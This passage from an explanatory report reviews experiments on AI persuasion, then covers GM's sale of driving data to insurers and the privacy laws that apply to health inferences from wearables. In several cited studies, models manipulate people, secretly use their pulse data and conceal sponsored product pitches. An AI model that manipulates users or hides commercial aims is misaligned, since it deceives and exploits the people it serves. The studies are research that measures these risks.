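Their own experiments included a similar choice. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and some participants chose between two invented health supplements. For sleep, one worked quickly but could cause morning grogginess, while the other was slower and safer. Participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, it changed more people's preferences than one-sided information cards did, but it didn't significantly change how many paid for a trial. The model had no data about anyone's sleep.

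In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but neither changed significantly more than the other, so counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure a model's influence.

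### Six facts about a debate opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up ten-minute online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

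| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no personal details | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds that are 81.2% higher mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details would be more persuasive than a human 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4% of the time. But this compares a machine that has the details with a human who doesn't. To isolate the effect of the details, the right comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4:

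1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, or 49% higher odds

The p-value for that comparison was 0.04, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 117%. The benefit of knowing the person could therefore be anything from negligible to very large. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal details, because the researchers found that its language was very similar with and without them.

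### Personal details against other causes

Also in 2025, *Science* published a far larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. They put people's initial opinions and reasons in the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included this information and demographic facts, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

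Without personalization, a conversation shifted opinion by 8.5 percentage points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. Other changes did more:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
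| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The two studies are compatible, since the range of plausible effects in the debates includes very small ones. Knowing the person may also help more in one task than in the other. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, which left room for few arguments, and knowing the opponent could help it choose them. A model that can write at length can offer many arguments, and people can find the ones that appeal to them.

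People also reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary conversation. The models in the *Science* study talked with participants for an average of seven turns, so even a model given no personal details could respond to what people said they believed. In the debates, participants argued an assigned side, so what they said revealed less about their own views. Nobody has tested these explanations directly. The *Science* figure is a much more reliable estimate of the average effect on political opinion.

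### What the 2026 experiments add

Tailoring an AI's answers to a person can make them less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), GPT-5.4 argued against expert advice about flood barriers in an invented city. It was most persuasive to the 407 participants when its tone was neutral and its answers weren't tailored. The tailored answers used phrases such as "based on your background in", which made the tailoring obvious and may have put people off, so the result may not apply to subtler tailoring.

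Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a profile from a questionnaire, another's remembered earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither. After the first day, the two personalized groups were less willing to follow the advice than the third group, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to use yet, so its instructions to personalize may have caused the difference. Willingness then rose in every group, and the group with questionnaire profiles caught up with the third.

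*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did consistently worse than generic ones. An advertiser who relied on a watch's inferences would often tailor appeals to the wrong sort of person.

The newest models seem to need little or no profile of a person to be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against human persuaders. In the first study, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers later limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely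 from how much information it can deliver.

This evidence is mainly about opinions, and what changes opinions may not change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points in the main comparisons. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). A small effect of personalization on opinions therefore doesn't rule out a larger one on purchases.

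### A chatbot that reads the pulse

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of sensor data. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much these signals had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

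Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations in which they started with a clear opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with signals and 12 of 46 without. Once they knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the signals' effect on their opinions didn't clearly change. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

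These effects are large, but the chatbot with signals also had different instructions. It asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which may have been more persuasive regardless of the person's pulse. In an earlier check, human judges rarely saw any emotional adaptation when the model had the instructions without data, so the data did matter, but another person's data might have worked just as well. A third version with the same instructions and someone else's pulse would have tested this. With only 24 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

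This experiment comes closest to a harmful use, since the sensing was secret and the chatbot argued against people's own views. But the topics were everyday ones, and the signals influenced what the chatbot said, not when it said it. No published experiment appears to have used sensor data to decide when to deliver a sales pitch or any other message that goes against the recipient's interests. Ethics committees have good reason to reject such experiments, and a company that ran one on its own customers would have little reason to publish the results.

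### Health messages at the right moment

Researchers have tested sensor-based timing in programs that aim to help people, known as just-in-time adaptive interventions. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two trials with 60 and 50 people, mostly students, who wore heart sensors. Their phones prompted them to do a one-minute breathing or attention exercise. Some prompts came at random, and others came when heart-rate variability had been unusually low for the person's level of movement in 13 of the past 28 minutes.

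People felt less stressed after the exercises, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and timing the prompts by sensor rather than at random made no difference. Heart-rate variability improved more after the sensor-timed prompts. But an unusually low reading tends to rise on its own, and every prompt led to an exercise, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

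Messages can also be mistimed for technical reasons. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (2025), Vinci, Sutton and colleagues gave 38 smokers a chest strap and wrist sensors meant to detect bad moods and smoking. The system failed to detect either as planned, so the researchers analysed messages that arrived at other times. In the second week, participants who had worn the sensors consistently still felt less negative after a message than when they received none.

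A phone app called Quit Sense, which uses the phone's sensors to offer support in situations that make someone want to smoke, had a more encouraging result. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, saliva tests confirmed that 11.5% of the people offered the app (about 12 people) had stopped smoking for six months, compared with 2.9% (about three) of those who got only a link to a website. The comparison group had no app, so the trial can't separate the benefit of good timing from that of the app's other features.

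The same problem affects programs that encourage exercise. The review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* reports gains of 489 and 1,327 steps a day among heart patients compared with usual care or no program. Compared with simpler apps such as step counters, the differences were smaller or negative. Sensor-timed messages can therefore help people, but there is little evidence that they work much better than the same messages sent at ordinary times.

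### From a sensor to manipulation

The argument that sensors will make AI manipulative has five steps: the AI's inference about a person is accurate enough, it reveals something useful for persuasion, the AI can act on it in time, the effect lasts, and the person doesn't notice.

Watches detect momentary mood poorly, as the Leiden study found, but measure sleep much better. A seller might not need to identify a person's mood, though. It could train a prediction head to recognize recordings made just before a purchase, using its sales records as labels. The model would then be trained to detect any pattern that precedes a sale, whether it reflects tiredness, boredom or payday. How well this would work is unknown.

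There is even less evidence that the inference would be useful. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can persuade people more easily when they are tired or stressed. A tired person might buy without thinking, but might equally ignore the message. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), but an agent can learn how much someone knows by asking.

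It is technically possible to act on sensor data in time. In the breathing trials, a heart sensor triggered messages within minutes, and ChatGPT can already send people updates about trends in their health data.

Some effects of AI persuasion last. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues measured opinions only straight after each conversation, so nobody knows whether adapting to someone's pulse has a lasting effect, though a brief effect can be enough to make a sale.

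The strongest evidence is on whether people notice the persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". The detection score below is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

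| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but the hidden pitch still achieved nearly twice the search page's rate. The labels helped more people detect the promotion without significantly reducing its effect. Noticing a promotion may therefore offer little protection, and a manipulative agent might not need the last step. These chatbots had no sensor data, so the experiment shows how easily an AI can steer a purchase without knowing anything about the buyer's body.

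### When a small average matters

If personalization adds only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, it may not seem worth worrying about. The usual reply is that a small effect adds up over many people and many messages. Suppose an assistant with 10 million users suggests a $30 supplement once a week, and 2% of them buy it each time. If tailoring increases sales by 5%, the share rises to 2.1%:

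10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 extra sales a week

That makes 520,000 extra sales a year, worth $15.6 million to the company, or an average of $1.56 per user. But if all the extra sales came from the most vulnerable 1% of users, those 100,000 people would spend about $156 more each. If researchers reported only the average, their result would be the same whether the extra spending was spread across all users or concentrated in this group. An experiment with 1,000 participants would include about ten people from the group.

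Scale alone is a weak reply to the objection, because it also multiplies the effect of untailored persuasion. In this example, the assistant would sell 200,000 supplements a week without knowing anything about its users. People may tire of weekly suggestions, but participants in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice as the days went on. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, which would give a persuasive agent more information to use.

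Selecting vulnerable people is the more serious concern, because it depends on knowing who they are. It also relies on what sensors do best. SensorFM predicted fairly well who takes medication for depression or anxiety, and very well who has a job, and neither prediction requires detecting a bad moment. The petition experiments suggest why selection could work, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A gambling company might similarly get most of its extra revenue from people who already gamble too much. A government could select citizens in the same way, as a later section discusses.

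No experiment has measured how much more such people would lose to an agent with their sensor data. Companies could find out from their own records by comparing the effects of tailored and untailored messages on the customers who spent the most, rather than on the average customer. European law bans some manipulative uses of AI, but a regulator would probably need those records to prove a violation.

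## Driving records sold to insurers: General Motors

An insurer that knows more about a customer can profit by changing the price, without persuading anyone. General Motors (GM) recorded how millions of Americans drove and sold the records to data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data about people who are not their customers. The brokers turned the records into reports for car insurers, and some drivers' premiums went up. State attorneys general say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

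The most detailed account comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. GM reached a final settlement with the FTC in January 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations.

### What the cars recorded

GM's cars have a built-in data connection called OnStar, which can give directions or summon help after a crash. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, GM used OnStar to run two pieces of software, which the FTC calls Task A and Task B.

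| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| What it recorded | Location, speed, direction and time | Hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 mph and seat-belt use, with time and location |
| How often | Every three seconds | Whenever one of these events occurred |
| Which cars | About 500,000 at first, later about nine million | Those enrolled in a feature called Smart Driver |
| Who received the data | Wejo, then Jacobs | Verisk, LexisNexis, Wejo and Jacobs |
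| Main uses | Road planning, advertising analysis, choosing sites for shops | Reports for car insurers |

At that rate, Task A collected 1,200 locations in an hour's drive. GM's contracts required coordinates to six decimal places, or about 11 centimetres. A car's satellite receiver is usually off by a few metres, so the last digits add little. The data was still precise enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage, and a month of another driver's data showed the usual trips between home and work. Wejo and Jacobs could license the data to other companies with GM's approval, and for a time those companies could also learn which radio station was playing.

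Insurers got their information through Task B. GM signed contracts with Verisk in 2016 and LexisNexis in 2019. It gave both brokers drivers' names and addresses, so neither needed the matching methods described earlier for anonymous recordings.

GM made about $20 million from the two brokers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). If the brokers bought data on all 10.3 million drivers, that is about $2 per driver.

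### One button for two features

Most drivers enrolled on a screen at the dealership while they were buying the car. The first page asked them to accept OnStar's terms. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that declining would deactivate all services, including automatic crash response.

The second page offered Smart Driver together with alerts for problems such as low tyre pressure. One button accepted both, so customers who wanted the alerts had to take the driving tracker too. The third page summarized the customer's choices and listed "Notifications" but not Smart Driver, so even a customer who took home a printout wouldn't have found it there.

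The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026) reports that GM defends the sharing by pointing to its user terms. GM's 2018 privacy statement said it might share data with insurers that set prices by how people drive, where customers had "elected to receive a service from them" or authorized the insurers to request it. A customer who read the whole statement would have expected GM to ask again before giving any insurer the data.

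Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports the states' allegations that dealership employees earned bonuses for enrolling customers and that GM ranked dealerships by enrollment. This would have given employees a reason to hurry customers through the enrollment pages. The states also allege that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers they weren't enrolled. GM later removed them from the program without telling them, and the brokers and insurers kept the data they already had.

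Drivers who opened Smart Driver in the app found badges and "streaks" for good driving. GM told them the feature was "not intended as an assessment of your compliance with driving laws".

### A file of 640 trips

In 2022 the price of insuring Kenn Dahl's leased Chevrolet Bolt rose by 21%. Dahl, who owns a software company near Seattle, had never been responsible for an accident. Other insurers also quoted him high prices, and an agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor (Hill, *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies*). The 258-page report covered 640 trips, listing the start and end time of each, the distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration (Kelley Blue Book, *Your Car May Snitch On Your Driving, Raise Your Insurance Costs*). Another driver, Temeika Clay, had her premium raised by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her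 driving (Volvoikar, 2026).

Neither case shows how much of the increase was due to GM's data. American insurers were raising prices generally in 2022, and Dahl's agent called the report only one factor. The letters that insurers sent to other drivers are better evidence because they include the insurers' reasons. The FTC describes notices in which insurers told drivers that they had refused or cancelled a policy, or raised its price, because of negative information in a broker's report.

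A driver who paid $2,000 a year for insurance and got an increase like Dahl's would pay $420 more, roughly 200 times what GM earned from selling that driver's data.

The records could also be unfair to a careful driver. The brokers linked each event to a person through the car's identification number, so hard braking by the owner's teenage son or a mechanic would count against the owner. A record of hard braking doesn't include the reason for it, which could be tailgating or a child running into the road. The speed threshold was the same everywhere, so driving at 81 mph would trigger a speed event even on the stretch of Texas highway where it is legal, while driving past a school at 50 mph would not. A driver can dispute a false entry, but would find it much harder to dispute an accurate one that is misleading.

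### Do hard brakes predict claims?

Insurers set prices roughly like this:

price = expected claims per year × average cost of a claim + expenses and profit

Insurers usually estimate the expected number of claims from facts such as age, address, type of car and past accidents. A careful 19-year-old therefore pays for other 19-year-olds' crashes and can't change that until they are older. Using postcodes can be worse, because they often reflect income and race. The best argument for using someone's own driving is that it seems a much fairer basis for a price.

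In *Unravelling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing*, Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018) studied young Belgian drivers whose insurer had put a recording box in their cars. Driving data improved predictions of how often they would claim, and it made gender redundant as a predictor. But these drivers had chosen a policy with a box, and the box recorded different things from GM's software. The FTC's complaint has no figures on how well GM's records predicted claims, or how much they added to what insurers already knew.

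As in the earlier base-rate example, even a useful score would be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of drivers make a claim each year, and a score picks out a fifth of them who are twice as likely to claim as the rest:

0.2 × 2r + 0.8 × r = 5%, so r = 4.2% and 2r = 8.3%

Charging the flagged drivers twice as much to cover claims would match their average cost, although about 92 in 100 of them would have no claim that year. Pricing by age also charges more to many people who have no claim, so this objection isn't specific to driving data. Pricing becomes unfair when someone is in the expensive group for a reason unrelated to how they drive.

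The brokers' reports included night driving, for example, and roads are probably more dangerous at night. But a nurse on night shifts can't avoid driving home at 3 a.m. An insurer that charges for night driving is partly charging for the nurse's job, so driving data has some of the same problem as postcodes.

Insurers such as Allstate, Progressive and Geico also say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). This may be true of drivers who know about the monitoring, but the argument fails for many of GM's customers, who didn't know and so couldn't respond to the reward. Secrecy could make the predictions more accurate, since people don't drive more carefully for a recorder they don't know about. The case against secret recording therefore has to rest on consent rather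 than accuracy.

Some GM customers may have paid less for insurance because of their driving data. They would probably never have found out, since the notices that alerted other drivers go to people whose reports count against them. The complaints that regulators collected don't show how many drivers paid less.

### What GM may no longer do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM from giving location data or records of driving events to consumer reporting agencies until January 2031, even if the driver agrees. These agencies, which include Verisk and LexisNexis, compile reports on people for companies such as insurers and lenders. The rest of the order lasts at least 20 years. GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or passes on such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies and recalls. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can't again combine them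 under one button. GM also can't make the car work worse for drivers who refuse, unless the affected feature technically needs the data.

Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. The insurers' group argued that it would hurt consumers, limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The last point has some merit, because a small insurer may not be able to afford its own tracking program and could buy the data from a broker instead. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to their insurer through an app or a device in the car. This preserves drivers' choice, but it does little for a small insurer that can't afford to run such a program.

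The order has some gaps. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, but it can resume business with them once they confirm that they got the request, even if they haven't deleted anything. The order covers data that algorithms derive from driving records only if the result is a location or one of the listed events, such as hard braking. Read literally, it might not cover a single risk score that GM calculated itself. The five-year ban applies only to sharing data with consumer reporting agencies, so GM may send records directly to an insurer if the driver expressly agrees.

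The order imposes no fine, but states have obtained payments from GM. California settled for $12.75 million in May 2026, and a court entered the *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) that month. On 29 October, 36 other attorneys general announced a $220 million settlement. It again requires drivers' consent, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), and Smalley reports that GM must also improve its supervision and training of dealership staff. The two settlements total nearly 12 times what GM earned from Verisk and LexisNexis, excluding its sales to Wejo and Jacobs.

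Texas sued GM in 2024 and is still seeking a jury trial and up to $10,000 per violation. Drivers have also brought a proposed class action, which the states' settlement doesn't resolve. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed part of the class action but ruled that GM, LexisNexis and Verisk must face most of the claims (Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026)).

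The companies had argued that driving data is public because people drive on public roads, according to Law360's *IN RE*. Anyone on the street can see a car brake, but not every trip it makes for six months. In 2020 an industry group that includes GM made much the same point in another court case, citing research that four random points in space and time identify a person with 95% accuracy.

### Where the chain could have broken

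GM had the best opportunity to prevent the sales, since it knew what it had told drivers and what the brokers intended to do. By 2018, its privacy assessments listed making money from the data as the main purpose of Task A. According to the California Attorney General, an internal GM program also required the company to tell customers which parties might receive their data. Deleting old records would have helped too, because GM kept Californians' driving data long after OnStar needed it and then sold it.

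The brokers could have refused any record without proof that the driver had agreed to the sale, and insurers could have demanded the same proof from the brokers. Both had less reason than GM to check, because the drivers' agreements were with GM.

Investigators found that GM's sales had not raised Californians' premiums, because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set prices. But the law did not keep drivers' trips private, since GM still sold the records of hundreds of thousands of Californians.

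Drivers could do little before their data was sold. Some cars from 2019 onwards had a setting that hid their location, but it was off by default and few people knew about it. The right to see a broker's file eventually proved more useful. Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman told LAist that the case started with one person who requested a report and found location data in it. Drivers received no letters from insurers as a result of the sale of Task A's data to Wejo and Jacobs, and GM never told them whether their car was among the nine million.

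### Google's promise about Fitbit

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, set limits on Google's use of Fitbit data before Google acquired the company. It approved the purchase in December 2020 after Google made ten-year commitments. Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbits and other wrist devices to target advertisements to people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It must store this data separately from the data it uses for advertising and let users refuse to have it used in other Google services, such as Search and YouTube. An independent trustee monitors compliance.

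Google's commitments to the Commission expire around the start of 2031, about when GM's five-year ban does, though the Commission may extend the advertising commitment by up to ten years. Google has said it won't use Fitbit health data for its ads anywhere, but the Commission can't enforce that promise for American or Indian wearers.

These commitments put few limits on SensorFM. They restrict advertising, not the training of health models, and were not written to deal with insurers or employers. The Commission's public summary covers sensor data and data that users type in, but doesn't mention inferences such as SensorFM's prediction of who has a job. The ban probably still applies to choosing advertisements with a score calculated from protected data, since that seems to be a use of the data, but the summary leaves this unclear.

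A regulator reviewing a merger has unusual power because it can block the deal until the company agrees to its terms, but it can only do this once. Google had owned Fitbit for more than five years by the time SensorFM showed what Fitbit data could reveal.

### Oura and Palantir

In August 2025 Oura announced that it would make smart rings in Texas for the US Defense Department. Its work for the department involved software from Palantir, which supplies data analysis to armies, intelligence services and immigration authorities. Many wearers concluded on social media that Palantir or the government would get their sleep and heart data, and some said they would stop wearing the ring. Oura says this flow of data never existed.

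Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, replied that Palantir had no access to customers' data and that Oura would never sell that data or share it unless the customer told it to. The company said the connection was a small contract, which came with an earlier acquisition, for a Palantir service that helps software meet the government's security requirements. It said the Defense Department's system was separate from the one for ordinary customers.

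Nothing made public in the dispute contradicted this account. A business relationship doesn't prove data sharing, though some wearers had treated it as proof. Still, Oura holds recordings on its own servers and could be legally compelled to hand some over. A soldier given a ring by the Defense Department may also find it harder to refuse to share data than someone who bought one.

Oura's customers had some power because they could complain and leave before any harm occurred, while GM's customers didn't know they had anything to complain about. But wearers can't inspect Oura's servers, and a company's assurance isn't enough by itself, since GM also stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data. An outside audit of where Oura sends its data would give wearers a better reason to believe Hale.

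## Which laws cover an inference

Laws, as well as assurances like Oura's, limit what a company may do with recordings from a wearable and with what its software infers from them. These limits differ greatly from place to place. Suppose a watch maker runs a prediction head on a customer's sleep, movement and heart-rate data and stores the result, "probably depressed", in her account. In Berlin or Seattle, the company would normally need her consent to calculate this, and she could later make the company delete it. In many other American cities, she might not even have the right to learn that the result exists.

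Laws differ in which inferences they cover, partly because they depend on different facts. America's main health-privacy law depends on who holds the information, Washington State's depends on what the information reveals about someone, and the European Union's AI Act depends on what a system is for.

### Why HIPAA misses the watch maker

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle records for them. A company that sells watches to the public is usually none of these. HIPAA therefore covers neither the wearer's heart rate nor the flag, although it would protect the same two words in a psychiatrist's notes. A US government health office, ONC (2016), pointed out the same gap for online health records that people keep outside the medical system.

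HIPAA can apply to data from a watch when the watch serves as an extension of a covered provider's services, according to the Maryland Health Care Commission (2022). If a cardiologist issues watches and the maker processes the recordings for the clinic, patients can ask to see their records and request amendments. If a patient buys her own watch and emails a sleep chart to the cardiologist, HIPAA protects only the cardiologist's copy.

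### What the Federal Trade Commission can punish

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries, so a watch maker that breaks a promise about health data can face a federal case. In July 2026 the FTC and authorities in California and Utah sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company. The suit alleges that the company shared health information with advertising platforms after assuring patients of privacy, according to Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims*. The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*), and the FTC has yet to prove them.

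The FTC's power over an inference that breaks no promise is less clear. In December 2024 it brought cases against the location-data brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. A commissioner's statement lists the sale of inferences about people's "medical conditions, political activities, and religious beliefs" among the practices the FTC called unfair in its Gravy complaint. But Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the cases only in part. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, he argued that the FTC Act doesn't limit how someone analyses data they acquired lawfully. Ferguson now chairs the agency, so it probably won't act against a watch maker over the flag alone if the maker had valid permission to record heart rate.

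The FTC can be tougher when a company obtained the data improperly. Its settlements with the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the diet company WW in 2022 required both companies to delete algorithms they had built from such data.

The agency also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps and devices outside HIPAA. Under the rule, a breach includes a company's own unauthorized disclosure as well as a hacker's attack. If the watch maker gave the flag to an advertising network without customers' permission, it would have to tell each affected customer within 60 days. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to FTC guidance.

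The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) explains that the agency meant its proposed definition of health information to cover inferences from unrelated facts, such as location and recent purchases. A flag derived from heart rate should fit that definition more easily. But the rule doesn't stop a company from calculating the flag or using it internally, and it gives the wearer no right to see or delete it. The rule is still in force. The agency withdrew an older policy statement on health apps in the second half of 2026, partly because the 2024 rule had superseded it, according to the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*.

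### Washington State counts inferring as collecting

The Washington State Legislature wrote the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) for companies that HIPAA does not cover. The act covers information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, and lists vital signs and bodily functions as examples. Both the watch's raw data and the flag qualify as this kind of information.

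The act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so it regulates calculating the flag even if the company already has the heart-rate data lawfully. A company may collect health data only with consent for a stated purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the customer requested. A customer who asks a watch to count steps has not requested a check for depression, so the company would need consent to run one. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so a single button like General Motors' would not be enough.

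Washington's My Health My Data Act can cover health information inferred from non-medical data. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the state Attorney General's Office, gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The score is health data, although a record of someone buying toilet paper normally isn't. The act also seems to cover mistaken scores, because it includes information that a company processes to "associate" someone with a health condition.

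The wearer can ask the company for the flag and a list of everyone who received it. She can also have the flag deleted, including from backups, and the company must pass her request on to the recipients, who have to delete their copies too. To sell the flag, the company needs her to sign a separate authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year, and it can't require her to sign in order to use its service. The act doesn't give her a right to correct the flag, so if she isn't depressed, her only remedy is to have it deleted.

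The attorney general and private individuals can enforce the act, though individuals must show injury to their business or property. The act exempts information that companies handle under certain other laws, including the federal credit-reporting law and state insurance privacy rules. An insurer that obtained the flag might therefore have fewer duties under the act than the watch maker that calculated it.

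### Other American states

California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies mainly to larger businesses. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's traits, such as psychological trends. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who request their data are entitled to these inferences. Consumers can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete is weaker because it covers only information the business collected from the consumer, and the watch maker could argue that it created the flag itself.

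Colorado's privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences", which include inferences about mental health, and generally require consent for them. A narrow exception allows a company to make an obvious inference without consent if it deletes the result within 24 hours and doesn't share it.

Biometric laws are much less useful for regulating inferences. Companies fear Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act because people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 without proving harm beyond the violation itself. But the act covers only fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face, so it leaves out pulse recordings. It also doesn't cover a depression flag, because the flag doesn't identify anyone.

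Several states have also passed laws on neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. Colorado's amendment covers such data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Connecticut's law, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. California's definition excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". In California, a headband that measured brain activity could therefore produce neural data, but an inference from a wrist pulse sensor would not be neural data, even though both devices could indicate the same mood.

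### Sensitive by deduction: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. It sets stricter rules for special categories of data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under an exception, which for a consumer watch is usually explicit consent.

The flag is still health data even though it includes the word "probably". In October 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from a German online pharmacy were health data. A reasonable probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough, even though the customer might have been buying it for someone else.

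The Court had already ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive because of what people could deduce from it. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials to publish declarations that named their partners. Readers could work out an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though a name is not normally sensitive. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies even if the information revealed is wrong or the company did not set out to learn it, so it also covers a mistaken inference that someone is depressed.

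These rulings make it hard to say where health data ends. Heart rate from a health watch almost certainly qualifies. Step counts might too, since a model can use them to estimate someone's risk of depression. In 2015 European data protection authorities advised that raw sensor data counts as health data when someone can use it, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health. By that test, more ordinary recordings become health data as foundation models improve, even if the law stays the same.

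### Seeing, contesting and deleting the flag

Under the GDPR, the wearer can ask for a copy of her personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data, so a company can't withhold the flag just because it is an assessment. The embedding used to produce the flag is also personal data if the company stores it with her account. The company has to answer in an intelligible form, and 768 unlabelled numbers would hardly qualify.

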